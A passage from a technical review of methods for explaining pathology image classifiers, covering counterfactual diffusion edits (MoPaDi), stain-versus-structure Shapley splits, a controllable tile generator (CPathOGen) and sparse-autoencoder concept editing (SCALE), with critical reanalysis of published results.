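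A small α doesn't make a shift meaningful. The universal pattern, for instance, might move embeddings far from those of any real hospital, and nearly all of that movement would end up in r. The test also covers only labelled factors, a limit that Grisi and colleagues acknowledge for their margin too. A centre label combines scanner, stain and preparation, so even a large α doesn't show which of them mattered.

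Slides from the same hospital can differ too. Ebbert and Della Corte took nine prostate slides from nine patients at one hospital and tested whether embeddings from seven foundation models could be used to identify which slide a tile came from. Accuracy was 81% to 90%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy must come from real differences between the patients' tissue, but staining differences between slides could also contribute. If a perturbation made a tile look more like one from another of these slides, the prediction could change for an irrelevant reason, even if the tile looked hardly any more like one from another hospital.

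## Separating stain from tissue structure in a microsatellite instability classifier

Measuring whether a changed tile has come to look more like another hospital's tiles requires slides labelled by hospital, and even a large shift doesn't show whether colour caused it. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) present a tool that doesn't need these labels, MoPaDi, in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. It redraws a tile so that a classifier changes its prediction, then estimates how much of the change in prediction came from the stain and how much from the tissue structure. They applied it to a classifier for microsatellite instability in bowel cancer, a label that nobody can determine with certainty by looking at a slide.

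### Moving an embedding along the gradient

MoPaDi uses a diffusion autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which represents an image in two parts, one for its meaning and one for its fine detail. In MoPaDi, the first part is an embedding z of 512 numbers, and the second is a field of noise, which MoPaDi computes by running the reconstruction process backwards from the real tile.

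The group trained the autoencoder on tumour tiles from TCGA bowel cancer slides, and then trained a multiple-instance classifier on its embeddings. To edit a tile, MoPaDi first encodes it as z and computes the gradient of the target class's logit s with respect to the 512 numbers. It then moves the embedding along that gradient,

ẑ = z + 512·α·∇s(z),

where α sets the size of the edit and ranged from 0.02 to 0.08 for this type of classifier. The decoder draws a new tile from ẑ and the original noise field. Finally, the encoder and classifier process the new tile like any other, so the measured shift belongs to an actual image and not just to an altered list of numbers.

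The gradient step is very similar to an attack. The fast gradient sign method, which replaces an image x with x + ε·sign(∇f(x)), also computes a gradient once and moves in a straight line to change a score. Neither formula contains information about tissue, and in both, many small changes can add up to a large shift. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) edit faces and handwritten digits in a similar way and describe their method as "in essence generating an adversarial example on the data manifold", meaning among realistic images.

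A direction computed only once may stop being useful as the embedding moves. *ACAT* (2023) illustrates with two brain scans how an edit based on a single gradient can fail to reach the target class. Most of MoPaDi's edits reached the target class, but the group had raised α in preliminary runs until the edits succeeded, so the high success rate is partly a result of the setup.

MoPaDi's gradient passes through the classifier but not the decoder. This keeps the calculation cheap, but it means that the classifier has to use MoPaDi's own embeddings. Goldwasser and Hooker instead repeat the update

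z ← z + η·∇f(G(z)),

where G draws an image from z, f is any classifier that reads images, and η is the step size. In principle, this would work for an existing classifier built on a foundation model such as UNI2-h. With a diffusion model it requires a gradient through every drawing step, which is expensive.

### What the decoder contributes

The decoder starts from the noise field and removes noise in steps, guided by ẑ. Because it was trained on real tissue, its output tends to look like tissue even though the gradient does not require that. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, show the same effect with an ordinary attack on photographs. They ran projected gradient descent with no limit on perturbation size, but passed each attacked image through a diffusion model before the classifier received it. The attack could then succeed only through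 changes that survived denoising, and these tended to be visible, such as an altered smile.

A realistic image can still be adversarial. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) defines on-manifold adversarial examples as realistic images for which the model's prediction has changed but the correct class has not. The decoder makes an edit easier to describe, but someone still has to judge whether the change is relevant to the label.

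The decoder can also introduce its own changes. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that methods of this kind explain one black box with another, so a reader can't tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the image generator. Jeanneret and colleagues had this problem with faces, where the diffusion model could alter the hairstyle in an edit meant to change the smile. They added a second stage that restores everything outside the most strongly changed regions. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) shows that the problem is general, because generators that reproduce the same collection of images equally well can still differ in what they change for the same edit.

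In bowel cancer, the decoder may have learned that lymphocytes and mucin often occur together. If the gradient step increases lymphocytes, the decoder might also draw extra mucin. A pathologist would report both changes, although the lymphocytes alone would have changed the classifier's prediction. Repeating the edits with a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, would help show which changes depend on the decoder.

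Kelly and colleagues change a classifier's prediction without using a generator. They take a scan classified as healthy and, in a small region, move the pixel values towards those of a similar scan classified as diseased until the prediction flips. They tested this on brain MRI and skin lesions. Every altered value has a known source, but the altered patch need not look like a real abnormality, which could make it hard to describe. They accept this because they aim to audit the classifier rather than simulate disease.

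Redrawing a tile changes it even when α is zero. Žigutytė and colleagues embedded 1,000 bowel cancer tiles and their unedited reconstructions with UNI2, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.837 between each tile and its reconstruction, where 1 would mean identical directions. Their prediction shift compares the edited tile with the original, so it includes any effect of redrawing. That effect is unlikely to explain most of the shift, because edits towards instability raised the logit and edits away from it lowered it. Running the classifier on the unedited reconstructions would measure the effect directly.

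### Two hybrid images

Many of the edited tiles visibly changed colour, which the group recognised as an effect of differences between hospitals. The average brightness of the nuclei also changed significantly. To find out how much the colour mattered, the group made two hybrid tiles for each edit, one combining the original structure with the edited stain and the other combining the edited structure with the original stain.

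They made the hybrids with the Vahadane method, which Ramakrishnan, Anand and Sethi (2019), in *Fast GPU-Enabled Color Normalization for Digital Pathology*, set out step by step. The method first converts each brightness value i to an optical density, log(i₀/i), where i₀ is the brightness of clear glass. It then looks for two matrices whose product approximates the densities V of the whole image:

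V ≈ WH.

W contains the red, green and blue values of the two stain colours. H contains the amount of each stain at every pixel, and so outlines the nuclei and the surrounding tissue. To transfer a stain, the software replaces W with the other image's colours, and keeps H but rescales it so that the darkest staining in the two images matches.

The classifier now has four images to score. Let f₀₀ be the logit for the original, f₁₀ the logit with only the new stain, f₀₁ the logit with only the new structure, and f₁₁ the logit with both. Each factor's effect may depend on whether the other has already changed, so the Shapley method averages the two cases:

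stain = ½[(f₁₀ − f₀₀) + (f₁₁ − f₀₁)]

structure = ½[(f₀₁ − f₀₀) + (f₁₁ − f₁₀)].

The two averages always add up to the full shift, f₁₁ − f₀₀. This invented example shows the calculation.

| Image | Stain | Structure | Instability logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tile | Original | Original | −3 |
| First hybrid | New | Original | −2 |
| Second hybrid | Original | New | 4 |
| Edited tile | New | New | 6 |

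The new stain adds 1 to the logit with the original structure and 2 with the new structure, so its contribution is the average, 1.5. The new structure adds 7 with the original stain and 8 with the new stain, so its contribution is 7.5. The two contributions sum to the whole shift of 9. Changing each factor separately would add a total of 8, and the method divides the remaining 1 equally between them. This equal division is a convention that the classifier doesn't determine, as with the two interacting pixels in the attribution example.

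### Results in 108 patients

The group edited the five tiles that contributed most to each slide's prediction and took the median for each patient. The table gives the medians across 108 patients, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

| Direction of the edit | Change in instability logit | Structure | Stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards instability | +8.9 (7.2 to 10.1) | +7.4 (5.7 to 8.7) | +1.1 (0.4 to 2.4) |
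| Away from instability | −7.6 (−9.0 to −6.3) | −6.6 (−8.2 to −5.0) | −0.7 (−1.9 to −0.1) |

The contributions do not add up exactly here because medians of separate quantities need not. Structure contributed more than stain in every patient. In edits away from instability, the two pulled in opposite directions in about a fifth of cases. (The group describes the 108 as test patients, although it reports holding out only a tenth of a cohort of about 600.)

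Stain's share is small, but it may still matter to a prediction. If the other class's logit stays the same, an increase of 1.1 in the instability logit triples the odds of instability, which raises a tile's probability from 50% to 75%. In the quarter of patients with the largest stain effects, the increase was at least 2.4, which would raise the same tile's probability to about 92% or higher. The other logit probably changes too. Applying the averages to the difference between the two logits would account for this without requiring new images.

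The edits also don't show how the classifier would respond to slides from a different laboratory. They follow the gradient towards whatever raises the logit fastest, so they could mostly change structure even if the classifier is quite sensitive to stain. A direct test would change only the stain on real tiles. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of this kind, which simulates staining changes towards measured targets and records how a model's performance shifts.

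The classifier was not very accurate. Its mean AUROC was 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on 105 patients from another collection, well below the median of 0.895 that Kanani and colleagues found for published models. The 0.67 partly reflects a difference in preparation, because the second collection was frozen tissue and the training slides came from formalin-fixed tissue. The group also assigned patients to training and test sets at random rather than by hospital, so centre signatures may have contributed to the 0.73.

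Žigutytė and colleagues treat the instability model mainly as a case study in auditing a classifier. This seems right, because even if a weak classifier relies mostly on tissue structure, that structure may have little to do with DNA repair.

### What the pathologists saw

Three pathologists reviewed 52 edits made for the instability classifier. They viewed each edit as a short sequence of images and used a checklist to record the features in the first and last images. Tiles edited towards instability tended to lose their glands and gain solid growth and mucin, and tiles edited the other way showed the reverse. An automated cell count also found more immune cells after edits towards instability. All of these changes match the features pathologists already associate with unstable tumours.

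The group's summary counts a feature as present if at least one of the three pathologists marked it. If each wrongly marked a feature in 10% of images, independently of the others, the summary would count it as present in 27%. The same rule applies to the first and last images, so the differences between them are more reliable than the percentages. But the pathologists saw the images in order and chose from a list of expected features. Mixing in edits of the same length along random directions would show how often they report typical signs of instability when the edits weren't chosen to change the classifier's prediction.

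In a separate blinded test, three pathologists and a trainee each judged whether 300 tiles from several cancer types were real or synthetic. They took 41.7% of the synthetic tiles for real but still did better than chance, and according to the group they were more accurate on the real tiles. Realistic tiles make an explanation more plausible but do not show that it is faithful to the classifier.

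Features that stay the same can be more informative than those that change. In lung cancer, MoPaDi edited tiles to look like the opposite subtype, and 98.8% of them changed class at one setting of α. Some tiles edited from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma still had visible squamous features, which the group takes as a hint that the classifier relies more on other features. If the prediction flips while a feature remains, that feature was not enough to keep the old prediction. When a feature does change, the change may have been needed to flip the prediction, or the decoder may just have added it.

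### Agreement from three other classifiers

The group also tested the edited tiles on three independent classifiers, built on the foundation models UNI2, Virchow2 and CONCH. As α increased, the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction. The editing process used none of these models, so a flaw specific to MoPaDi's encoder is unlikely to explain the result.

The three classifiers were less independent in other ways, because the group trained them on the same patients with the same labels. If one hospital in the training set had more unstable tumours than the others, all four classifiers could have learned features specific to that hospital. Foundation models can also share weaknesses. For example, the same noise pattern disrupted both UNI2-h and Virchow2. Classifiers trained on patients from other hospitals would provide stronger evidence, particularly if the group also ran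 the stain–structure split on them.

Agreement also doesn't show that MoPaDi's classifier used the features a pathologist sees in the edited tile. If the decoder adds mucin that MoPaDi's classifier ignores, the other three may respond to the mucin and raise their scores. Their agreement would then confirm only that the tile looks like an unstable tumour. To explain MoPaDi's classifier, an experimenter would have to change the mucin and the lymphocytes separately and measure the classifier's logit each time.

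### What the structure component can contain

Stain transfer does not cleanly separate stain from tissue structure, so the group calls the split approximate. In *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways of adjusting a tile's colours. They used a structural similarity index, where 1 means unchanged, to measure how well each method preserved the appearance of nuclei. The Vahadane method was in a middle group that scored between 0.88 and 0.91, and scores across all methods ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. A hybrid that should differ from its source only in stain may therefore also have slightly different nuclei, and the calculation would attribute their effect to stain.

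Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the method sometimes swapped the two stains or tinted the empty background, and they corrected both faults in their own version. Estimating the stain colours is hardest when a tile has a few very dark nuclei or a lot of white space. A hybrid with swapped stains would show pink nuclei on blue tissue, and we could learn nothing about either component from its logit.

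Tissue changes can also end up in the stain component. If an edit adds many dark lymphocytes, the darkest haematoxylin in the tile may become darker. Rescaling the first hybrid to match would then darken the original tile's nuclei too, even though the staining had not changed.

The opposite error is more serious for the group's conclusion that structure dominates. H records every variation in the amount of stain from one pixel to the next, including glands and lymphocytes but also scanner sharpness, compression traces, and faint textures that no pathologist uses. The decoder could have drawn any of these. The +7.4 is therefore the effect of everything that the transfer did not treat as stain, and only part of that may be what a pathologist would call morphology. Slightly blurring all four images, the same check that can expose fine noise in an attacked tile, would help show how much of the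 +7.4 came from fine texture.

### Applying the split to adversarial noise

No one seems to have published an attempt to apply this split to an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Judging from the formulas, faint noise should hardly change the stain colours, because the method estimates them from the whole tile. The first hybrid, which combines the original structure with the attacked tile's stain, would then be almost identical to the original tile. The noise could appear only in the second hybrid, as small variations in the amount of stain at each pixel.

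However, the second hybrid may not keep all of the noise. Each pixel has three colour values but only two stain amounts, so the stain amounts cannot represent some of it. Rounding pixel values when saving the hybrid could remove more. The table gives invented logits for different amounts of surviving noise, assuming an attack that raises the instability logit from −3 to 6.

| Noise surviving in the second hybrid | First hybrid | Second hybrid | Stain contribution | Structure contribution |
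|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Some | −3 | 1 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| None | −3 | −3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the first row, the split attributes the whole shift to structure, even though no nucleus or gland has moved. Someone who took "structure" to mean morphology would mistake a spurious shift for a meaningful one. In the last row, half of the shift appears to come from the stain, although the stain colours did not change. The transfer destroyed the noise, and the formula divided the missing effect equally between stain and structure.

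Publishing all four logits would reveal the last case, because the attacked tile's logit changes while neither hybrid's does. An experimenter could also separate the attacked tile into W and H and recombine it with its own colours. If the logit dropped from 6 back to −3, the separation must have removed whatever had raised it. The same control would be useful for MoPaDi's edits, since both hybrids go through the stain transfer but the original and edited tiles don't.

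In the closest existing work, *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, Hong (2026) attacks a tumour classifier by changing only the stain. Hong uses projected gradient descent to find the stain colours and amounts that most increase the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the resulting images. Slide-level accuracy on lymph nodes from an unseen hospital was 93.9%, compared with 63.9% after ordinary training. Hong uses these attacks to make the classifier more robust, not to explain its predictions.

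They could also be used to test the split. An attack that changes only the stain colours should yield a stain contribution close to the full shift and a structure contribution near zero. It would be best to keep the stain amounts fixed, because Hong's limits allow them to change by up to 98.7%. A reduction that large in haematoxylin would nearly erase the nuclei, which provide much of the evidence for a tumour.

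## Generating tissue with one property changed at a time

MoPaDi starts with a prediction to reverse, and pathologists then work out what changed in the tissue. An experimenter can instead change one tissue property by a known amount and measure the effect on the prediction. Singhal and Rai (2026) built an image generator, CPathOGen, for this purpose. It produces pairs of H&E tiles that should differ in a single named property, such as nuclear size or stain brightness. The edits do not depend on any classifier, so an experimenter can test several models on the same pairs, and a prediction that stays the same is also informative.

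*WBCAtt+* (2026) describes a small proof of concept for blood cells, in which a generator altered the size of a cell and how much of it the nucleus fills. These two properties largely separate monocytes from lymphocytes. Tissue is harder to control because a tile contains many cells, and their arrangement may matter as much as their shape.

### A cell map, 16 numbers and a shared seed

Like MoPaDi's decoder, CPathOGen is a diffusion model, but it starts from random noise instead of noise computed from a real tile. Its inputs are a map with the position and type of every cell (tumour, immune, stromal, necrotic or normal epithelial) and a list of 16 numbers for the shape and colour of the nuclei. These numbers cover area, perimeter, elongation, solidity (how free the outline is of notches), local contrast, and the red, green and blue values. In each block of the network, the 16 numbers set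 a multiplier γ and an offset β for every internal feature h, which becomes γh + β.

To make a pair, the experimenter generates a baseline tile, changes one property, and generates the tile again from the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise. With a new seed, the same instructions would produce a different piece of tissue, and it would be unclear whether the changed property or the new tissue had altered the prediction. Sharing the seed removes most of this problem, but other features may still change because the property's new value affects every denoising step. Both tiles are also synthetic, and neither reproduces a particular patient's tissue.

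Singhal and Rai trained the generator on about 1.4 million tiles from 1,114 breast cancer slides in TCGA. Outlining the cells in that many tiles by hand is impractical, so a generator of this kind depends on software for its maps and measurements.

### Checking that the requested change appeared

A generated tile can differ from what was requested, so Singhal and Rai ran three cell-analysis programs on 1,000 generated tiles and compared the detected cells with the requested ones. As a control, they compared each map with a real tile from another patient.

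| Analyser | Total cell count | Count of each cell type | Cell positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellViT++ | 0.952 | 0.612 | 0.726 |
| HoVer-Net | 0.908 | 0.525 | 0.625 |
| StarDist | 0.928 | not applicable | 0.798 |
| Unrelated real tile | −0.031 | −0.020 | 0.134 |

The counts are scored by rank correlation and the positions by F1, which falls when cells are missing or extra. StarDist scores highest on position partly because it ignores cell type, while the other two programs have to match both position and type.

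A cell counts as correctly placed if it lies within 12.5 micrometres of the requested spot. *Morphometric grading of invasive ductal breast cancer. I. Thresholds for nuclear grade* collects average nuclear areas for breast cancer, most of them between 24 and 68 square micrometres, or about 6 to 9 micrometres across for a round nucleus. A cell counted as correct can therefore be more than a nucleus's width out of place. This tolerance is good enough for checking the overall arrangement, but not for moving one particular cell.

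It is hard to tell what causes the weaker agreement on cell types, because the analysers also make mistakes. *APSeg* (2025) gives CellViT, the predecessor of CellViT++, quality scores of 0.58 for tumour nuclei, 0.42 for inflammatory nuclei and 0.15 for dead nuclei. The check is also not fully independent. According to *Evaluating New AI Cell Foundation Models on Challenging Kidney Pathology Cases* (2025), the developers of CellViT++ fine-tuned it on PanNuke, whose tiles come from TCGA, the archive that also supplied CPathOGen's training slides.

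The shape and colour controls did better. When Singhal and Rai varied one of them and kept the rest fixed, the measured property followed the requested order almost perfectly, with a median rank correlation of 1.0 for size, elongation, contrast and all three colours. The correlation for solidity was lower, at 0.9 with two analysers and 0.5 with StarDist.

A rank correlation of 1 shows that the changes were in the right order, but not that they were the right size. If requests for increases of 1 and 2 units produced increases of 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation would still be 1. It also doesn't show that other properties stayed the same. Like MoPaDi's decoder, the generator may add features that were correlated with the requested change in its training slides, such as one hospital's compression traces whenever it draws large nuclei. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that unmodelled properties may change.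 An experimenter could check for hospital traces with the centre directions used to study hospital signatures, since a change in nuclear size should not move a tile's embedding towards any hospital.

### Measuring how far a prediction moves

Singhal and Rai tested classifiers that predict a breast tumour's PAM50 subtype, a classification based on the activity of 50 genes. Each classifier gives four probabilities. If they are p₁ to p₄ for the baseline tile and q₁ to q₄ for the edited one, the total variation distance is

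½ Σₖ |qₖ − pₖ|.

The distance is the amount of probability that an edit moves from some subtypes to others, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If the probabilities go from (0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10) to (0.35, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10), the distance is 0.2 and the predicted subtype changes. If the leading probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the distance is also 0.2, but the prediction stays the same. Singhal and Rai therefore also report the flip rate, the share of edits that change the predicted subtype.

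The table gives the average distance for six kinds of change. Tumour–immune mixing moves immune cells from among the tumour cells into separate areas without changing the number of either type of cell. Rotation turns the finished tile in 90° steps and doesn't involve the generator.

| Change | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain brightness | 0.169 | 0.218 | 0.246 |
| Rotation | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.109 |
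| Larger nuclei | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.260 |
| Irregular nuclei | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| Number of immune cells | 0.167 | 0.199 | 0.257 |
| Tumour–immune mixing | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.158 |

Singhal and Rai treat stain brightness and rotation as nuisances, which shouldn't affect the subtype, and the other four changes as biological. Their biology-to-nuisance ratio is the average distance for the biological changes divided by the average for the nuisances. The ratio is 0.2267 / 0.1773 = 1.28 for UNI2-h, 1.14 for CTransPath and 1.07 for ResNet-50, and the 95% confidence intervals all lie above 1. They conclude that the models respond more strongly on average to the biological changes than to the nuisances.

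### The ratio without rotation

All three models responded much less to rotation than to stain brightness, so averaging the two responses lowers the ratio's denominator. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from the published averages, and Singhal and Rai's confidence intervals do not apply to them.

| Model | Published ratio | Against stain brightness alone | Against rotation alone |
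|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.29 |
| CTransPath | 1.14 | 0.79 | 2.05 |
| UNI2-h | 1.28 | 0.92 | 2.08 |

Every ratio falls below 1 when the comparison uses stain brightness alone. The published ratios are above 1 because they also include rotation. The ranking changes too, with CTransPath dropping from second place to last and UNI2-h losing its lead over ResNet-50.

The ratios also depend on which biological changes are included. Tumour–immune mixing had the smallest effect of the four in every model. Without it, the ratios against stain brightness are 1.00 for ResNet-50, 0.88 for CTransPath and 1.02 for UNI2-h. Whether a ratio falls above or below 1 therefore means little. It is safer to conclude that brightness moved these subtype predictions about as much as changes to the nuclei or immune cells did, and somewhat more in CTransPath. Changing brightness alone flipped between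 35% and 39% of the predictions.

Singhal and Rai also tested four models that predict survival. The models' ratios against stain brightness alone are 1.07 for ResNet-50, 0.95 for both CTransPath and UNI2-h, and 1.30 for PathLUPI, which they used without further training. These figures are rougher because each edit replaced only one of a patient's 16 tiles and moved the survival probability by at most about two percentage points.

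Rotation is a fair nuisance to test because a slide has no correct way up. Including it in an average is a problem, though, because a model's response to rotation depends heavily on how its developers trained it. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (Elphick, Turajlic and Yang, 2024) compared twelve foundation models and found that those trained on rotated tiles had significantly more stable embeddings. If a developer made the UNI2-h classifier completely insensitive to rotation, its ratio would rise from 1.28 to 1.85, even if its responses to stain and tissue stayed the same.

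Rotating a tile by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, while every other edit redraws the tile and may introduce unintended changes. These side effects can add to the response measured in the numerator of the ratio, but not to the rotation figure. To test stain without them, an experimenter could brighten the finished baseline tile by adjusting its pixel values directly, then compare the response with that for the generated version.

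A large movement of the embedding doesn't always shift the prediction much. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) measured how 25 kinds of image change affected six encoders, on a scale where each encoder's most disruptive change scores 1. For UNI2-h, a quarter turn scored 0.51 and a shift in hue only 0.02. Yet the subtype classifier built on UNI2-h responded more than twice as strongly to stain brightness as to rotation. Hue and brightness are different properties, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they fit the earlier point that a movement affects a prediction only to the extent that it lies along the direction the last layer uses.

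### Whether the doses are comparable

Singhal and Rai measure their edits in standard deviations, up to two, so that a change in colour and a change in nuclear size are equally unusual among the training tiles. This is a sensible way to keep the edits realistic, but it doesn't make them equally large for diagnostic purposes. *Sampling and sensitivity analyses tools (SaSAT) for computational modelling* notes that, for standardised variables in general, one standard deviation of one variable need not be comparable with one standard deviation of another.

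The standard deviation of stain brightness depends on which laboratories contributed slides. TCGA has many contributors, so its stain varies a lot, and two standard deviations is a big change. If a generator were trained on slides from fewer laboratories, with half the spread in brightness, the same nominal dose would be half as large. If the response also halved, the published ratio for UNI2-h would rise from 1.28 to about 1.96 without any change in the classifier. Rotation has no standard deviation, so a quarter turn can't be expressed on this scale.

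Schoenpflug and colleagues based their doses on measurements instead. From images of the same tissue prepared with different staining protocols and scanners, they selected the palest and darkest staining and the most and least similar pairs of stain colours, then applied those properties to real bowel cancer slides. Their haematoxylin intensities ran from 0.68 to 3.22, close to the range of 0.57 to 3.10 in the slides they tested. A laboratory can compare its own slides with these numbers much more easily than with "two standard deviations". Doses for nuclear area could likewise be given in square micrometres, ideally matched to the differences between tumour grades.

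Schoenpflug and colleagues also measured how staining affected AUROC. Across 306 classifiers for microsatellite instability, it varied by between 0.007 and 0.079 over the original and four simulated staining conditions. This shows whether the stain made the models worse at ranking patients, which the distance between two predictions cannot show. But AUROC misses changes in the scores that preserve the ranking. If darker staining lowered every patient's logit by 2, the AUROC would stay the same, although many patients might fall below the threshold for a positive result. The two kinds of measurement are therefore best used together. Schoenpflug and colleagues list the stability of the scores as future work.

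### Sensitivity to biology and correct use of it

The total variation distance measures how much a prediction changes, but not in which direction. Suppose larger nuclei should make the aggressive basal-like subtype more likely. Given larger nuclei, one classifier moves 0.2 of its probability from luminal A to basal-like, and another moves 0.2 the other way. Both changes count equally in the ratio, although the second is in the wrong direction. Singhal and Rai say that the ratio measures relative sensitivity, not biological correctness.

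In the survival results, for example, PathLUPI had the highest ratio of all, 1.76, mostly because it responded strongly to the number of immune cells. But it put only 60% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of survival, where random guessing would get 50%. UNI2-h, whose ratio was 1.11, got 67%.

A model can respond to a biological property in the right direction and still be using a shortcut. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026) describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples in which models predicted molecular biomarkers partly from other features that tend to accompany them, such as tumour grade. The models were substantially less accurate within narrower groups, such as high-grade breast cancers. On some tasks they scored just over 80%, while grade alone gave about 75%. A subtype classifier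 that used nuclear size only as a stand-in for grade would score well on the biology-to-nuisance ratio but distinguish subtypes poorly among tumours of the same grade.

A synthetic tile has no genes to test, so no one can say how far a subtype prediction should move when the nuclei grow. A nuisance change, such as one in brightness, should not move the prediction at all. The nuisance responses are therefore easier to interpret on their own than as part of a ratio, and I would put more weight on the 35% to 39% flip rate for brightness than on any of the ratios.

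Even brightness can carry information about the tumour. Abel, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *AI powered quantification of nuclear morphology in cancers*, list the coloration of nuclei, along with their size and shape, among the features that pathologists use for grading. They also predicted some breast cancer subtypes moderately well from measurements of the nuclei, including staining intensity. CPathOGen's colour controls describe the nuclei, so a classifier could respond to a "darker stain" as it would to the dark nuclei of a high-grade tumour. A real difference in staining would normally darken the surrounding tissue as well. Darkening only the nuclei in one tile and the whole tile in another would help to show whether the classifier is responding to staining or to signs of tumour grade.

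### Noise that the controls cannot describe

CPathOGen tests properties that someone has named in advance. For example, editing stain brightness can reveal whether a classifier relies on it. But an experimenter who wants to know what the noise did to an attacked tile has no named property to edit. Faint noise leaves the cells in place and barely changes the average shape or colour of the nuclei, so the original and attacked tiles have nearly the same map and 16 numbers. Given the same seed, the generator would draw nearly the same tile for both, without the noise.

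This is a serious gap, because the encoders may be most sensitive to noise. In the tests by Bhat and colleagues, turning random pixels black or white disrupted five of the six encoders the most of the 25 changes. A shift in hue scored 0.11 or less for all six.

The named edits could still partly describe an attack, because each gives a direction that an experimenter could use in the same way as the centre direction in the test for hospital signatures. If the attack closely matched the brightness direction, that would mean the noise affected the model much as a brighter stain does. CPathOGen provides no way to identify whatever the named directions leave unexplained.

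The universal pattern might be an exception, because its dark spots resemble nuclei. An experimenter could add the pattern to breast tiles and run a cell-analysis program on them. If the program found extra nuclei, CPathOGen could generate clean tiles with extra cells in the same places. A similar shift in predictions on the clean tiles would support the idea that false nuclei disrupt the models. If the predictions hardly changed, fine texture would be the more likely cause. The program is also a neural network that the pattern may disrupt, so someone would have to check by eye that the perturbed tiles appear to contain the nuclei it found.

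## Editing learned tissue concepts across whole slides

CPathOGen can only change properties on a predefined list. A sparse autoencoder instead learns features from a foundation model's embeddings, so it may also pick up properties that nobody thought to name. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses such features to redraw tissue across a slide until a classifier changes its prediction. The same kind of autoencoder can also measure how much of an attacked tile's embedding its features fail to describe.

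### From a feature to an edited slide

The group trained its autoencoder on UNI2-h embeddings of 141.1 million tiles, from 10,484 TCGA slides covering 32 cancer collections. The autoencoder turns the 1,536 numbers of an embedding z into 12,288 feature activations, and training pushes most of these towards zero. A linear decoder then rebuilds the embedding approximately:

ẑ = Σₖ aₖdₖ + c,

where aₖ is the activation of feature k, dₖ is the feature's direction and c is a constant. To see what a feature represents, the group looks at the ten tiles that activate it most. One feature's top tiles show striated muscle, for example.

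For each task, the group trained an attention-pooling classifier on the same embeddings. They then averaged every feature's activation over each training slide, weighted by the classifier's attention. The target concept is the feature whose average rose most from the original class to the target class.

The edit moves a tile's activations a towards a prototype p, the average activations of the concept's ten top tiles. It then decodes the result and mixes it into the original embedding:

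a′ = (1 − s)a + sp

z′ = (1 − β)z + β(Σₖ a′ₖdₖ + c).

The group normally used s = 0.9 and β = 0.1. A diffusion model generates new tissue from z′ in blocks of 4 by 4 tiles. It replaces the middle four tiles, blends the new image lightly into the surrounding tiles, and starts the next block from the updated image so that neighbouring edits join up. UNI2-h then encodes the new tiles, and the classifier scores the slide again.

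Because the decoder is linear, these formulas simplify. The decoded prototype is just the average, m, of the ten tiles' reconstructed embeddings. If the autoencoder reconstructs the original tile well,

z′ ≈ 0.91z + 0.09m.

The edit therefore moves the embedding 9% of the way towards the average of ten real tiles. The autoencoder selects those tiles but has almost no influence on the step itself. Surprisingly, this short step turns normal tissue into visible tumour, so the diffusion model must amplify it considerably. Comparing the finished tile's embedding with z′ would measure this amplification.

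### How much tissue had to change

Qin and colleagues tested nine kinds of edit on 134 slides from 101 patients, starting with the tiles with the most attention. In the prostate tasks, the classes are Gleason patterns, which grade a cancer by how far its glands have broken down. Pattern 5 is the worst.

| Edit | Share of tiles edited | Probability of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, pattern 4 to 5 | 1% | Above 0.9 |
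| Colon, normal to tumour | 6% | Close to 1.0 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | 25% | Close to 1.0 |
| Breast, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Lung, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Head and neck, papillomavirus to none | 50% | Close to 1.0 |
| Head and neck, no papillomavirus to papillomavirus | 100% | About 0.7 |
| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 4 | No figure given | Rose more gradually |
| Prostate, patterns 1–3 to 5 | No figure given | Rose more gradually |

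Attention pooling could explain why the figure for prostate is as low as 1%. The autoencoder's training slides had about 13,500 tiles on average, so 1% of a typical slide is 135 tiles, or about 2.2 square millimetres of tissue. If each of those tiles had 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they would account for about half of the slide's attention. A small area of pattern 5 can also affect the grade.

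Still, when so few tiles determine the prediction, a minor flaw in the generated tissue might flip it. To test this, an experimenter could replace the same 135 tiles with real pattern 5 tissue from other patients, as in the tile-insertion experiments. If the real tissue moved the prediction much less than the generated tissue, the classifier would probably be responding to something the generator had added.

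At the opposite extreme, redrawing every tile of a virus-negative tumour raised the predicted probability of papillomavirus only to about 0.7. The classifier presumably relies on something that the chosen concept doesn't include. This may be tonsil tissue, which Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suspected a similar model of detecting.

### What the pathologists compared

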